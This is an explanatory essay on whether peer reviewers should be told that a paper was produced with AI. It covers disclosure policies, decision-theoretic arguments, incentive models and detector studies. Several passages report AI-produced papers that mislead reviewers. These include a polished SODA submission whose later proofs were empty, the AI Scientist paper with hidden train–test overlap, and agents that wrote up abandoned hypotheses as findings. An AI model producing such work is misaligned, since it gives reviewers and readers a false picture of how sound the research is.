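# Should peer review hide from reviewers that a paper was produced with AI?

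## What does it mean to hide AI provenance from a reviewer?

In peer review, experts read a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. AI systems now help write many of the papers submitted, and a few papers are entirely the work of an AI system. A paper's AI provenance is the information about which parts of the research an AI system produced, and how. Many venues require authors to report this information in an AI-use statement. Researchers and editors disagree about whether reviewers should read that statement before scoring the paper.

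An early example comes from a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning. The company Sakana AI and its university partners had built The AI Scientist, a system that proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code, analyses the results and drafts the paper. With the organisers' consent, they entered three of its papers among the workshop's 43 submissions. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) says reviewers knew that they might be reading an AI-generated paper, but not whether any paper assigned to them was one. One line of the technical report says the reviewers learned of the experiment only afterwards, which conflicts with the rest of that report. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough to meet the usual standard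 for acceptance at the workshop, which accepted about 70 percent of submissions. The developers then withdrew it, as they had arranged beforehand. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) explains that they did not want to set a precedent before the field had standards for disclosing and evaluating such work.

The paper tested whether penalising abrupt changes in a neural network's internal representations would help the network to generalise, and found that it did not. The reviewers liked the clear negative result and asked for a better motivation, other network architectures and more varied tasks. The developers also checked the code and found that roughly 57 percent of the data overlapped between the training set and the test set. A model can look better than it is when it is tested on examples from its training data, so the overlap could make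 the results meaningless. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the technical report on the system, does not list the overlap among the reviewers' criticisms. The developers still rated the paper a borderline accept for a workshop.

Suppose the same paper reaches an editor in the ordinary way, with an honest statement that an AI agent planned and ran the experiments. The editor can pass the statement on to reviewers or withhold it. A reviewer who reads it may open the code and find the overlap, or may take a point off the score without opening the code. A reviewer who never sees the statement will probably write much the same review as the workshop's reviewers did.

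### Who scores and who decides

At a journal, an editor picks the reviewers, reads their reports and makes the decision. Large conferences spread this work over more people. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), a study of reviews at ICLR, describes the process there. Reviewers bid for papers that suit their expertise, and an algorithm assigns them. Usually three or more reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10, with 5 and 6 being borderline. The authors reply, an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection, and senior area chairs and program chairs make the final decision. Because the people who score a paper rarely decide on it, a venue can give reviewers and decision-makers different information.

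Venues already withhold some information during review. In single-anonymous review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not know who reviewed it. Double-anonymous review also hides the authors' names from reviewers, so that an author's fame or university does not affect the score. Either arrangement can reveal or hide AI use. A double-anonymous conference can remove the names and leave the AI-use statement in the manuscript, while a single-anonymous journal could show the names and remove the statement. In provenance-blind review, reviewers are not told whether or how the authors used AI, while in source-labelled review they are. Reviewers at the ICLR workshop knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, so the review of each paper was provenance-blind.

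### How much the AI did

"Produced with AI" can describe anything from a paper whose punctuation AI corrected to one that no human wrote. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the AI-use statements of 160 submissions to ICLR 2027 to prepare for an experiment on how such statements affect ratings. They set aside one paper that mentioned AI only as part of its method, and sorted the other 159 by the largest role AI had played. They also added one level at each end of the scale, though no statement in the sample matched either.

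| Level | What the AI did | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | 0 |
| Writing | Polishing, translation, literature search, formatting, figures | 61 |
| Code | The above, and help with writing or debugging code | 37 |
| Research help | The above, and input for the authors to act on: ideas, feedback on design, analysis, help with proofs | 37 |
| Agent | Research work largely on its own, such as running experiments | 24 |
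| AI author | Ideas, code, experiments, analysis and text | 0 |

The counts depend on what authors chose to report. Some wrote only that AI helped to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean help with grammar or with much of the research. Leysen and colleagues put such cases at the lowest level the wording allowed, so the true numbers at higher levels may well be larger.

Work in the lower rows is AI-assisted, meaning that people directed it and used AI for some tasks, while work in the last row is AI-generated, meaning that the AI did most or all of the research and writing. A paper from an agent can be either. AI-generated papers already exist. Prothom Alo's *এআইয়ের সহায়তায় লেখা গবেষণাপত্রের মালিক কে*, a Bengali news report on who owns AI-assisted papers, says that OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026 with an AI as the only author. Several mathematicians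 said they could not follow many of the proofs.

This scale omits two things that matter to a reviewer, selection and checking. Nobody edited the successful AI Scientist paper, but people chose three ideas from about forty that the system had proposed, ran each idea several times and submitted the best manuscript from each. A reader who knows only that "AI did everything" will not know how many other attempts failed. Two papers could also truthfully carry the same label even if their authors checked them very differently. Some authors go through every step that an agent took. But *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes a submission to SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, whose authors confirmed that large language models (LLMs) had written all of it and that they had never read it.

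### Three questions about disclosure

People who argue about disclosure tend to treat three questions as one: whether authors must report their use of AI, who can read the report, and what that reader may do with it. A venue can answer each separately.

Most large venues require authors to disclose AI use. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies and found that nine of the ten required disclosure in some form. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, reports that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* does not require AI disclosures, although AI used to conduct the research still belongs in the methods section.

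Eight of the nine organisations in Li's sample have authors put their statement on AI use in the manuscript, where reviewers and later readers both see it. The publisher Wiley has authors put it in the cover letter, which only the editors see. An editor may want the statement in order to know what to have checked. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* that a hiring committee uses past papers to predict what a person will be able to do, so it has to separate the human contribution from the machine's. A journal can help the committee do this by printing the statement with the published paper, whether or not reviewers saw it.

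Venues have mostly not said what a reader may do with the disclosure statement. Li found no document that told reviewers how to weigh an author's disclosure. Wiley promises in its guidelines for authors that "AI use in manuscript development is not grounds for rejection", but does not repeat this in its guidelines for reviewers. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), writing for the medical journals *JCI* and *JCI Insight* in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, say that there should be no "penalty" for using AI and that the statement exists to inform readers. By contrast, another journal's policy, which appears in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading*, leaves editors and reviewers to judge whether the authors' use of generative AI was appropriate.

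Whether authors must disclose AI use is a separate question from whether reviewers should see the disclosure, and some familiar arguments bear on only one of them. Turner objects that a dishonest author can simply leave the box unchecked, which is a problem for the duty to disclose. Turner also objects that an honest statement makes a reviewer suspicious. That objection applies only to showing reviewers the statement, so a journal with no other worry could keep the duty and remove the statement from the reviewer's copy. Leysen and colleagues suggest requiring the statement "without passing it on" at venues that use AI systems as reviewers. This need not be hard to arrange, since ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* already has authors report AI use on the submission form as well as in the paper. A conference could send the form to its chairs and hold back the section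 in the paper until after the decision.

### The arrangements on offer

Venues have more to choose from than showing the statement or hiding it.

- Under full blinding, neither the reviewers nor the person who decides learns how the authors used AI until the decision is final. Authors may still have to disclose, and readers may still see the statement once the paper is out.
- Full labelling puts the statement in front of everyone from the start. A venue gets this arrangement, whether or not it has thought about it, when it asks for the statement in the manuscript and sends the manuscript out unchanged.
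- With editor-only disclosure, as at Wiley, the reviewers score the paper without the statement and the editor reads their reports with it.
- A venue can let provenance trigger extra checks, so that heavy use of AI leads to a demand for evidence and leaves the score alone. The journal that has its reviewers judge whether AI use was appropriate also reserves the right to ask authors for their prompts.
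- Reviewers can score before disclosure: they record a rating blind, then read the statement, and may change the rating only under rules fixed in advance.
- AI-generated papers can go to separate venues, where every reader knows what they are. Sakana AI gave the unsettled question of whether such papers belong in the same venues as human work as its reason for withdrawing its own.
- Bans remove the question for any author who obeys them. The 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society forbade text generated by LLMs, except where the text served as experimental data.

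Some of these can be combined. For instance, if only the editor sees the statement, the editor can ask a reviewer for an extra check of the code without saying why.

### Two opening positions

One side holds that a paper should be judged by its content. Castellacci and colleagues report that defenders of this view contrast science with chess, where a computer's help counts as cheating because the game exists to test unaided reasoning. Science exists to produce knowledge, so on this argument a better result is better however it was produced. Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer does not mark a paper down because a master's student, rather than the professor, collected the data, and should probably treat an AI tool the same way. On this view, the questions to ask are still those listed in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026): whether the data are reliable, the methods transparent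 and the results reproducible, and who answers for the work. Turner adds that people misspecify models and cite the wrong papers at least as often as AI does, so an editor has to check the evidence in any case. His argument depends on that comparison of error rates, which is an empirical question.

The case against hiding AI provenance starts with how little of a paper reviewers may examine. ICLR encourages but does not require reviewers to look at supplementary material such as code. SODA promises authors only that the abstract and first ten pages will be read, and leaves the rest to the committee's discretion. Kretschmer, who served on the SODA 2027 committee, handled 42 papers and judged at least 12 of them to be low-quality and AI-heavy. Half of the 12 were obvious at a glance. Of the others, one received good scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages and had not noticed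 that the later proofs were empty. They presumably assumed, as reviewers always have, that the care visible in the pages they read extended to the pages they skipped. An AI system can write a polished opening with no real proof behind it, and a reviewer who does not know that an AI wrote the paper has no special reason to doubt that assumption. Castellacci and colleagues also worry that if nobody can reconstruct how a result was produced, nobody can confirm that the process was traceable and reproducible.

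Kretschmer describes only the papers he handled as a committee member, and his account does not establish that a label would have prevented the experts' mistake. SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but he calls the rule vague and full of holes, and says that authors who broke it wasted reviewers' time and were rarely disciplined. A reviewer who read one of the later proofs at random would have caught the problem without a label, and anyone who opened the workshop paper's code could have found the overlapping data. A defender of content-first review can therefore say that both papers failed on their content. The reply is that reviewers don't have time to open every file and read every proof, so they need some way to decide where to look, and how a paper was produced is one of the few clues they can have before they start checking.

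## Can a review process work better by knowing less?

If a paper's origin is a clue to whether it is sound, an ideal reviewer should want the clue. This follows from the principle that anyone estimating a probability should use all the relevant evidence at hand, which Rudolf Carnap named the principle of total evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931. A card drawn from a full pack lies face down on a table. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13, or about 23%. On a closer look, the card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Each figure is correct relative to some of the evidence, but a gambler would rather bet using the second. An AI-use statement is like the mark, because it puts the paper in a group with its own base rate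 of sound papers.

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on all the available evidence to one based on only part of it, if both are correct. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", by proving that a person who chooses rationally can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding.

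### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

Take an editor who must choose an act *j*, such as accepting or rejecting a paper. The paper may be sound or unsound; call these hypotheses Hᵢ, and let uᵢⱼ be the value of act *j* if Hᵢ is true. The AI-use statement can come out in several ways, Eₖ. Now define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

which is the part of act *j*'s expected value that comes from the cases where the statement is Eₖ. An editor who decides without reading the statement has to choose one act for all of these cases, and can expect at most maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An editor who reads it first can choose the best act in each case, and can expect Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).

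The second quantity is never smaller than the first. The editor who reads the statement can still choose the act that the other editor would have chosen, and will choose differently only to do better. The two quantities are equal only if a single act is best whatever the statement turns out to be. Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used, gave the same reason: "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted by Wheeler in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). Good also applied the proof to evidence that a person already holds, by treating a look at one's own records as an observation. The proof therefore covers an editor who has the AI-use statement on file and is wondering whether to open it.

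The proof depends on assumptions that Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that looking at something doesn't change it. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Another is that the person looking is certain to update correctly on the result and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who does better not to look, because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.

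A journal can violate both assumptions. Its reviewers may overreact to the word "AI", which is a mild case of the prisoner's trouble. Its authors know what the reviewers will see and may write different papers because of it.

### When checking makes provenance redundant

How much an ideal reviewer would gain from knowing a paper's provenance depends on what else the reviewer knows. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this in a 2007 post, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on the site Read the Sequences. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, a listener should believe the geologist sooner. If both then present full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out, the geologist's standing should count for little or nothing more.

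Yudkowsky's simplest example is a sprinkler that runs for part of the night and wets a pavement. Someone who knows only that it is night should think the pavement is slightly more likely to be slippery. In probability terms, the sprinkler "screens off" the night, meaning that once they know the sprinkler is running, learning that it is night adds no information about the pavement.

A paper's provenance is in the position of the night. The way that people and machines made the paper affects its contents (the steps of the proof, the data, the code), and the contents determine whether it is sound. So for a reviewer who knew the relevant contents completely,

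P(sound | contents, provenance) = P(sound | contents).

No reviewer knows a paper's arguments completely. Yudkowsky adds two qualifications for human experts, and both apply here. The listener has to be able to follow the argument, since otherwise its apparent strength rests on trust in the speaker. And a good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, which nobody can discover by studying the argument alone. In a paper, the missing evidence may be thirty failed experiments that came before the reported one. Once a reviewer has followed every line of a proof, its origin adds little information about whether it is correct. But reading every line of an experimental paper may not reveal how many runs came before the published one, and the paper's origin is evidence about that.

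### A worked example

Suppose that 30% of the human-led papers submitted to a journal are sound, and 10% of the AI-generated ones. All the numbers in this example are invented, and how far real base rates differ is an empirical question. A light review passes 80% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones. Of every 100 human-led papers, 24 sound ones and 21 unsound ones pass, so a human-led paper that passes has a 24/45, or 53%, chance of being sound. Of every 100 AI-generated papers, 8 sound ones and 27 unsound ones pass, so the chance is 8/35, or 23%. A deep review passes 95% of sound papers and 2% of unsound ones. The table shows the probability that a paper is sound at each stage, and the last row is for a reader who knows only that the two kinds arrive in equal numbers.

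| Provenance | Before review | After passing a light review | After passing a deep review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led | 30% | 53% | 95% |
| AI-generated | 10% | 23% | 84% |
| Unknown | 20% | 40% | 92% |

The light review widens the gap between human-led and AI-generated papers from 20 points to 30, while the deep review narrows it to 11. Neither closes it, because a pass multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by the same number for both kinds. That number is the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 2.7 for the light review and 47.5 for the deep one. The odds start at 3 to 7 for a human-led paper and 1 to 9 for an AI-generated one, which is 0.26 times as high, and that proportion stays the same however good the review. The deep review narrows the gap in probability only because it brings both probabilities close to 1.

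Good's theorem shows what the label is worth. Suppose the journal gains a point for each sound paper it publishes and loses one for each unsound paper, so it should publish any paper that is more likely sound than not. It receives 100 papers of each kind. After a light review without the label, a paper that passes has a 40% chance of being sound, so the journal should publish nothing and scores zero. With the label, it can publish the 45 human-led papers that passed and score 3. After a deep review, it should publish every paper that passes and scores about 35, with or without the label. The label has no value here because passing papers of the two kinds have an 84% and a 95% chance of being sound, both above the journal's standard. It would have some value at a journal that required a 90% chance.

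In this example, a deep review without labels outperforms a light review with them by more than ten to one. The comparison leaves out the time reviewers spend on deep reviews.

### Fluent prose and other cues

The example assumes that reviewers make the same mistakes with both kinds of paper. That will often be false, because whether a paper was produced with AI also affects what a reviewer should infer from everything else in it.

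Good prose used to take effort, and authors who wrote carefully had often run their experiments carefully too. Suppose that 30% of human-led papers and 10% of AI-generated papers are sound. If 80% of sound human-led papers read fluently and 40% of unsound ones do, fluency doubles the odds that a human-led paper is sound, which raises the probability from 30% to 46%. If 95% of AI-generated papers read fluently whether they are sound or not, fluency is no evidence that they are sound, and the probability stays at 10%. A reviewer who gives fluency the same weight in an AI-generated paper as in a human-led one will put the probability at 18%.

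The same mistake can affect the review itself. If a light review relies partly on polish, it may pass half of the unsound AI-generated papers instead of 30% of them. An AI-generated paper that passes then has a 15% chance of being sound, down from 23%. The experts who gave the SODA submission good scores could have avoided this error if they had known that its polished opening was no guide to the rest, even without a low opinion of AI.

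This is a better argument for telling reviewers than the base rate. A base rate lowers a reviewer's estimate of every AI-generated paper, good or bad, by the same factor, while knowing which cues have lost their meaning lets the reviewer ignore those and look at others. But the argument weakens as AI use spreads. Once AI has polished the prose of most submissions, reviewers should stop treating fluency as a sign of care in any paper, and they don't need a label to do that.

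### Reviewers who misjudge the evidence

Good's editor weighs the AI-use statement correctly. Suppose instead that the journal's reviewers believe only 2% of AI-generated papers are sound, when the true figure is 10%. They will give an AI-generated paper that passes a deep review a 49% chance of being sound, and the journal will reject it. Out of 100 AI-generated submissions, the journal loses between 9 and 10 sound papers in order to avoid about 2 unsound ones, and its score falls from 35 to 27. With a light review, the same false belief does no harm, because the journal should have rejected those papers anyway. So prejudice about the label does the most damage after a deep review, when the label is also less useful than it would be after a light one.

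Savage's freedom to ignore an observation is of little use to these reviewers, because they don't know they are wrong. In *No Peeking*, Ballantyne and Celniker therefore argue that review should hide whatever isn't good evidence for the question a reviewer has to answer, unless hiding it has a significant downside. They grant that hiding information could in theory make judgements worse. If 95% of an author's past papers are good, and a reviewer tells good papers from bad less reliably than that, the reviewer would do better to trust the record. But they deny that a reviewer could ever make use of this, because the public record omits the author's rejected papers, the members of a team change, and a scientist's standards may slip after tenure. Since a reviewer can't tell when the record is a reliable guide, Ballantyne and Celniker count it as irrelevant to the task.

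Research on hiding authors' names gives some support to the idea that reviewers can do better by knowing less. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field study of submissions to a meeting on judgement and decision-making, compared scores from reviewers who could and could not see the authors' names. According to Ballantyne and Celniker, reviewers who saw the names favoured senior co-authors and marked down Asian authors, but their scores were no better at predicting talk quality, attendance or later publication. The study concludes that the reviewers' preferences did not rest on well-calibrated beliefs. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes another conference, where hiding names nearly eliminated the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior applicants without harming the selection of good papers.

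Reviewers' beliefs about AI-generated papers are probably worse calibrated than their beliefs about professors. AI systems change every few months, so a reviewer's impression may come from models that authors no longer use. Reviewers also see a skewed sample, because they notice the bad AI-generated papers but may mistake good ones for human work. On the other hand, reviewers can learn something about how an experiment was run from a paper's provenance, but not from an author's name. Ballantyne and Celniker themselves hold that what counts as good evidence depends on what other evidence is available. So provenance may be irrelevant to a reviewer who has rerun the code but quite relevant to one who has only read the paper.

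Uncertainty about the base rate causes a different problem. Wheeler argues that Good's guarantee can fail even for a careful person deciding alone, if that person's uncertainty is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. An editor might know that 20% of all submissions are sound and that half are AI-generated, but have no idea how the two kinds differ. Before reading a paper's AI-use statement, the editor gives the paper a 20% chance of being sound. Afterwards the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, whether or not the paper is AI-generated. Statisticians call this dilation. If the editor publishes only when even the lowest estimate is high enough, reading the statement will lead them to reject papers they would otherwise have published. After a deep review, a paper has a 92% chance of being sound if the editor hasn't read the statement, which is well above most standards,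 but anywhere from 0 to 97% if they have. Such an editor has a reason not to read the statement, although a bolder one who settled on a best guess would not.

### Counting the same discount three times

Even when reviewers and an editor all know the true base rates, they can together discount an AI-generated paper too heavily. In the example, the correct adjustment is to multiply the odds by 0.26 once. Suppose two reviewers and an editor all see the statement. Each reviewer makes the adjustment before choosing a score. The editor treats the two scores as independent evidence about the paper's content, combines them, and then adjusts for AI again. Together they have applied the discount three times, which multiplies the odds by about 0.018 instead of 0.26.

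Suppose the reviewers' combined findings amount to one deep pass. An AI-generated paper with those findings should stand at 84%. With the triple discount it stands at 26%, and the journal rejects it. If the editor averages the reviewers' assessments instead of treating each as fresh evidence, the discount enters only twice, and the paper ends at about 58%. Nobody here is prejudiced, and each person's reasoning would be correct if that person were deciding alone.

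The error lies in how the editor combines the evidence. Yudkowsky points out that we can't weigh two pieces of evidence together until we know how they depend on each other. In his example, knowing that the sprinkler is on makes a slippery pavement 90% likely, and knowing only that it is night makes it 9% likely. Knowing both still makes it 90% likely, because the night matters only through the sprinkler. Similarly, a low score from a reviewer who has read the AI-use statement already partly reflects that statement. If the editor then weighs the statement too, it is partly counted twice, and the editor can't correct for this unless the reviewer says how much it affected the score. The AI use could also go uncounted if each person assumes that somebody else has allowed for it.

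A venue can prevent both mistakes by giving one person the job of weighing provenance. If the reviewers score without seeing the disclosure statement and the editor reads it, the editor applies the discount once. This argument supports editor-only disclosure even if the reviewers' judgement is sound. It does not support full blinding, which removes the correct discount along with the repeated ones.

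### What authors do when they know what reviewers will see

So far we have assumed that the papers are the same whatever the journal knows about them. In practice, authors consider the review process when deciding how carefully to work, so knowing less can help even a journal whose staff reason perfectly.

Wheeler describes a game, due to the economist Martin Osborne, in which one player does worse by being better informed. At first, neither player knows which of two equally likely states they are in. The second player's best choice is a safe one, the first player responds in a way that suits them both, and each receives 2. If the second player learns the state and the first player knows this, the first player expects her to exploit the information and switches to a defensive move, which leaves her with at most 1.5. Ignoring the information would not help her, because the first player has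 no reason to believe that she will ignore it.

Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, apply this kind of reasoning to evaluation, with academic refereeing as one of their cases. In their model, an author has high or low ability and decides how much effort to put into a project. The evaluator then receives an imperfect, subjective signal of the project's quality and accepts or rejects the project. At the start, the evaluator can choose informed review, which reveals the author's ability, or blind review, which does not. The evaluator cannot commit in advance to a standard for acceptance, so once the project arrives, they will accept it if it looks good enough given everything they know by then.

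Under informed review, this makes the standard too strict for low-ability authors and too lenient for high-ability ones. Both reduce effort, as the worked example shows. An AI-generated paper starts with odds of 1 to 9 of being sound, so it needs evidence that multiplies those odds by 9 before the journal should publish it. Passing a light review multiplies them by only 2.7. If the journal knows the provenance, it will reject the paper whatever the reviewer finds, and the author gains nothing by checking the AI's work. Now suppose 80% of a well-regarded author's papers are sound. A paper of theirs that fails a light review is still 53% likely to be sound, and an informed journal will publish it, so that author has no reason to make an effort either.

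Blind review applies one standard to every paper. Suppose that one submission in ten is AI-generated and the rest are human-led papers from the example. A paper that passes light review then has a 51% chance of being sound, just enough to justify publication, so a journal that does not know the provenance publishes every paper that passes. Authors can now raise an AI-generated paper's chance of publication from 30% to 80% by making it sound. At first, though, only 23% of the AI-generated papers that the journal publishes will be sound. Publishing them benefits the journal only if authors respond to the incentive by checking more, and this raises the share of AI-generated submissions that are sound from 10% to more than 27%. A journal that knows which papers are AI-generated could promise to publish all of those that pass. But while it expects only one in ten AI-generated submissions to be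 sound, it has a reason to break that promise once the papers arrive.

Taylor and Yildirim find that, in their model, the evaluator should prefer blind review when most authors have high ability, when acceptance is worth a lot to the author, or when the signal of quality is precise. Informed review is better in the opposite conditions. Droege (2019), in *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*, explains two of these results. When most applicants are able, motivating them matters more than telling them apart, and when the signal is precise, knowing an applicant's ability adds little to it.

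Several of the assumptions fit AI-produced papers well. Reviewers' judgements are subjective and noisy. Publication matters greatly to careers, which favours blinding. Li's survey showed that venues have made hardly any commitments about how a disclosure will count. The author's effort corresponds naturally to the work of checking what the AI produced.

Other assumptions in the model do not fit AI use. In the model, ability is a fixed trait that an informed evaluator observes directly, whereas authors choose whether to use AI and report it themselves. A discount on AI-generated work may therefore push some authors to do more of the research on their own, which is a benefit if their own work would be sounder and a waste if the AI would have done it just as well. The discount also gives authors a reason to disclose their AI use vaguely or not at all. If they do, the journal doesn't learn how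 they used AI, and the discount no longer encourages them to do more of the research themselves.

The model also assumes that each author has only one project. Checking an AI-generated paper takes work, but producing another may take very little. If light review passes 30% of unsound papers, somebody who submits ten unchecked papers to a journal that publishes every paper that passes can expect to publish three. Blind review rewards both this strategy and careful checking, while labels would block the strategy wherever authors told the truth. Many such submissions would also change the overall mix. In the example, once AI-generated papers make up more than about 14% of submissions, a paper that passes light review is less than 50% likely to be sound. A journal that cannot tell AI-generated papers from others should then stop publishing either kind on the basis of light review alone. Taylor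 and Yildirim's condition also supports labeling in this case, because informed review is better when most projects are weak.

Droege drops a further assumption, that the evaluator has no prejudice. In her model of orchestra auditions, an evaluator dislikes hiring women, who play as well as men of the same ability. Above a certain level of bias, the evaluator does better with a screen because able musicians then prepare hard and weak ones stay away. This advantage is no longer certain if a performance is too unreliable a guide to the effort behind it, and a light review of a paper may well be that unreliable. An audition screen can hide a player's sex without hiding the sound of the playing, but the words in an AI-use statement that trigger prejudice also inform the reviewer, so a screen can't remove the prejudice and keep the information.

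A model by Boleslavsky and Carlin gives a reason not to take the incentive argument too far. They find that more informative evaluation of any kind tends to make people invest less in the quality of their projects, so funders may end up carrying out fewer good ones. If that held for journals, it would be as much an argument against careful refereeing as against labels, and few editors would give up careful refereeing because of it. The case for hiding provenance in particular has to rest on the narrower claim that people who submit AI-generated papers would check them more carefully if a good review could still get them published.

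## How much does AI provenance say about a paper's quality?

The worked example assumed that 30% of human-led papers and 10% of AI-generated papers are sound. The real rates are hard to measure because someone would first have to establish which papers are sound. Several venues have instead compared review outcomes for papers with a lot of AI-written text and papers with little of it.

A workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, received 143 submissions in 2024 and 801 in 2026, when it met at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Its program chairs often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed, so they tried to find out how much of the text AI had written. They ran every paper through Pangram, software that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text. Pangram splits a paper into chunks and gives each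 a probability of being AI-written, and the chairs calculated the share of chunks that scored above 0.75. In over 90% of the spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, that share was less than a quarter. It rose through the lower tiers and was highest among papers that reviewers had rejected or the chairs had turned away before review.

The spotlight figure gives the share of the best papers that contain little AI text, but an editor wants to know what share of the papers with a lot of AI text are good. That also depends on how common AI text was among all submissions. Suppose exactly 90% of spotlights fall below the line. If 70% of all submissions do too, a paper below the line is almost four times as likely to become a spotlight as one above it. If 85% do, it is only 1.6 times as likely. However, the chairs also checked acceptance rates directly and found that papers that read as heavily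 AI-generated were accepted much less often.

Part of the pattern at the bottom comes from the chairs' procedure. They ran Pangram on the abstracts to pick candidates for desk rejection, and one of them then read each flagged paper. They rejected only those with an incomprehensible abstract or badly fabricated references. These two screens removed 59 papers.

### Larger samples

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period at the management journal *Organization Science*. It used Pangram to score the abstracts of all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, with the nearly two years before ChatGPT as a baseline. Carrigan, in *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you get them*, quotes the finding that manuscripts scoring above 30% had desk-rejection rates nearly 30 percentage points higher than those scoring below. Carrigan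 also quotes the rate of invitations to revise and resubmit, which was 3.2% for manuscripts scoring 70% or more and over three times that for low-scoring ones. According to Newport, in *Easy is Overrated*, the journal desk-rejects nearly 70% of manuscripts that made heavy use of AI.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much someone who hasn't opened the manuscript can learn from the label. If about 10% of low-scoring manuscripts get an invitation to revise, a high score multiplies the odds of getting one by about 0.3. That is close to the 0.26 in the worked example, although being invited to revise is not the same as being sound. Most manuscripts fail whether their score is high or low. An editor who learned only that the score was high would go from being 90% sure that a manuscript will fail to 97% sure.

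Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, also found that average review scores fell as the share of AI text in a paper rose. Emi analysed about 19,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 for Pangram, the company that makes the detector used. The detector classified more than half the text as AI-generated in 9% of the submissions. The analysis missed some fully AI-generated papers that the conference had already desk-rejected and taken down. Reviewers may also have been reacting to the AI-use statements in the papers.

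The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) screened 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten of its journals between 2021 and 2024 for AI-generated text. infoDOCKET's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025) reports that 23% of the 2024 abstracts probably contained AI text. According to a *Nature* passage quoted in a Slashdot comment, editors were twice as likely to desk-reject the flagged submissions in 2025. The AACR found higher desk-rejection rates for AI text wherever the authors' institutions were, so the gap is not simply due to more papers from countries where English is a second language.

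### When complex prose stops being a good sign

The other claim in the worked example, that AI changes what a reviewer should infer from good prose, has better evidence. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before or without peer review. To detect AI-written text, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They measured the complexity of the writing by reversing the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer. Their proxy for quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

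More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among preprints with no sign of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. Promotional language showed the same reversal. So did reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Those scores are a useful check because preprints posted in spring 2024 had little time to be published by the June cutoff, although the analysis adjusts for the month of posting. The data suggest that a reviewer who thinks better of an LLM-assisted paper because of its complexity, at least, is adjusting their judgment in the wrong direction. This is worse than in the worked example, where fluency in an AI-generated paper was no evidence either way.

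Complexity and fluency are different qualities, though, and journals disagree about whether complexity is good. Gartenberg and colleagues use the same Flesch score, with its ordinary sign, to measure writing quality, so they count its fall of 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026 as a decline. Labeling a paper as AI-produced would help a reviewer who mistakes difficult writing for deep thinking, but an editor who already dislikes long words and dense sentences has little to gain from the label.

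### What experts find in the research itself

All of these studies infer AI use from wording. Kirgis, Gupta and their colleagues instead started with research they knew an AI system had done.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took a research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data reaching a tabular model has drifted from its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in API credit, rented processors and access to the open web to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

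The agents did the engineering with almost no human help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, and people had to fix only one software bug. The agents' judgement was much weaker. They began with reasonable hypotheses, close to ones the human authors had first tried, but dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data and wrote up the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could exist. A second attempt at that question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software, failed in similar ways.

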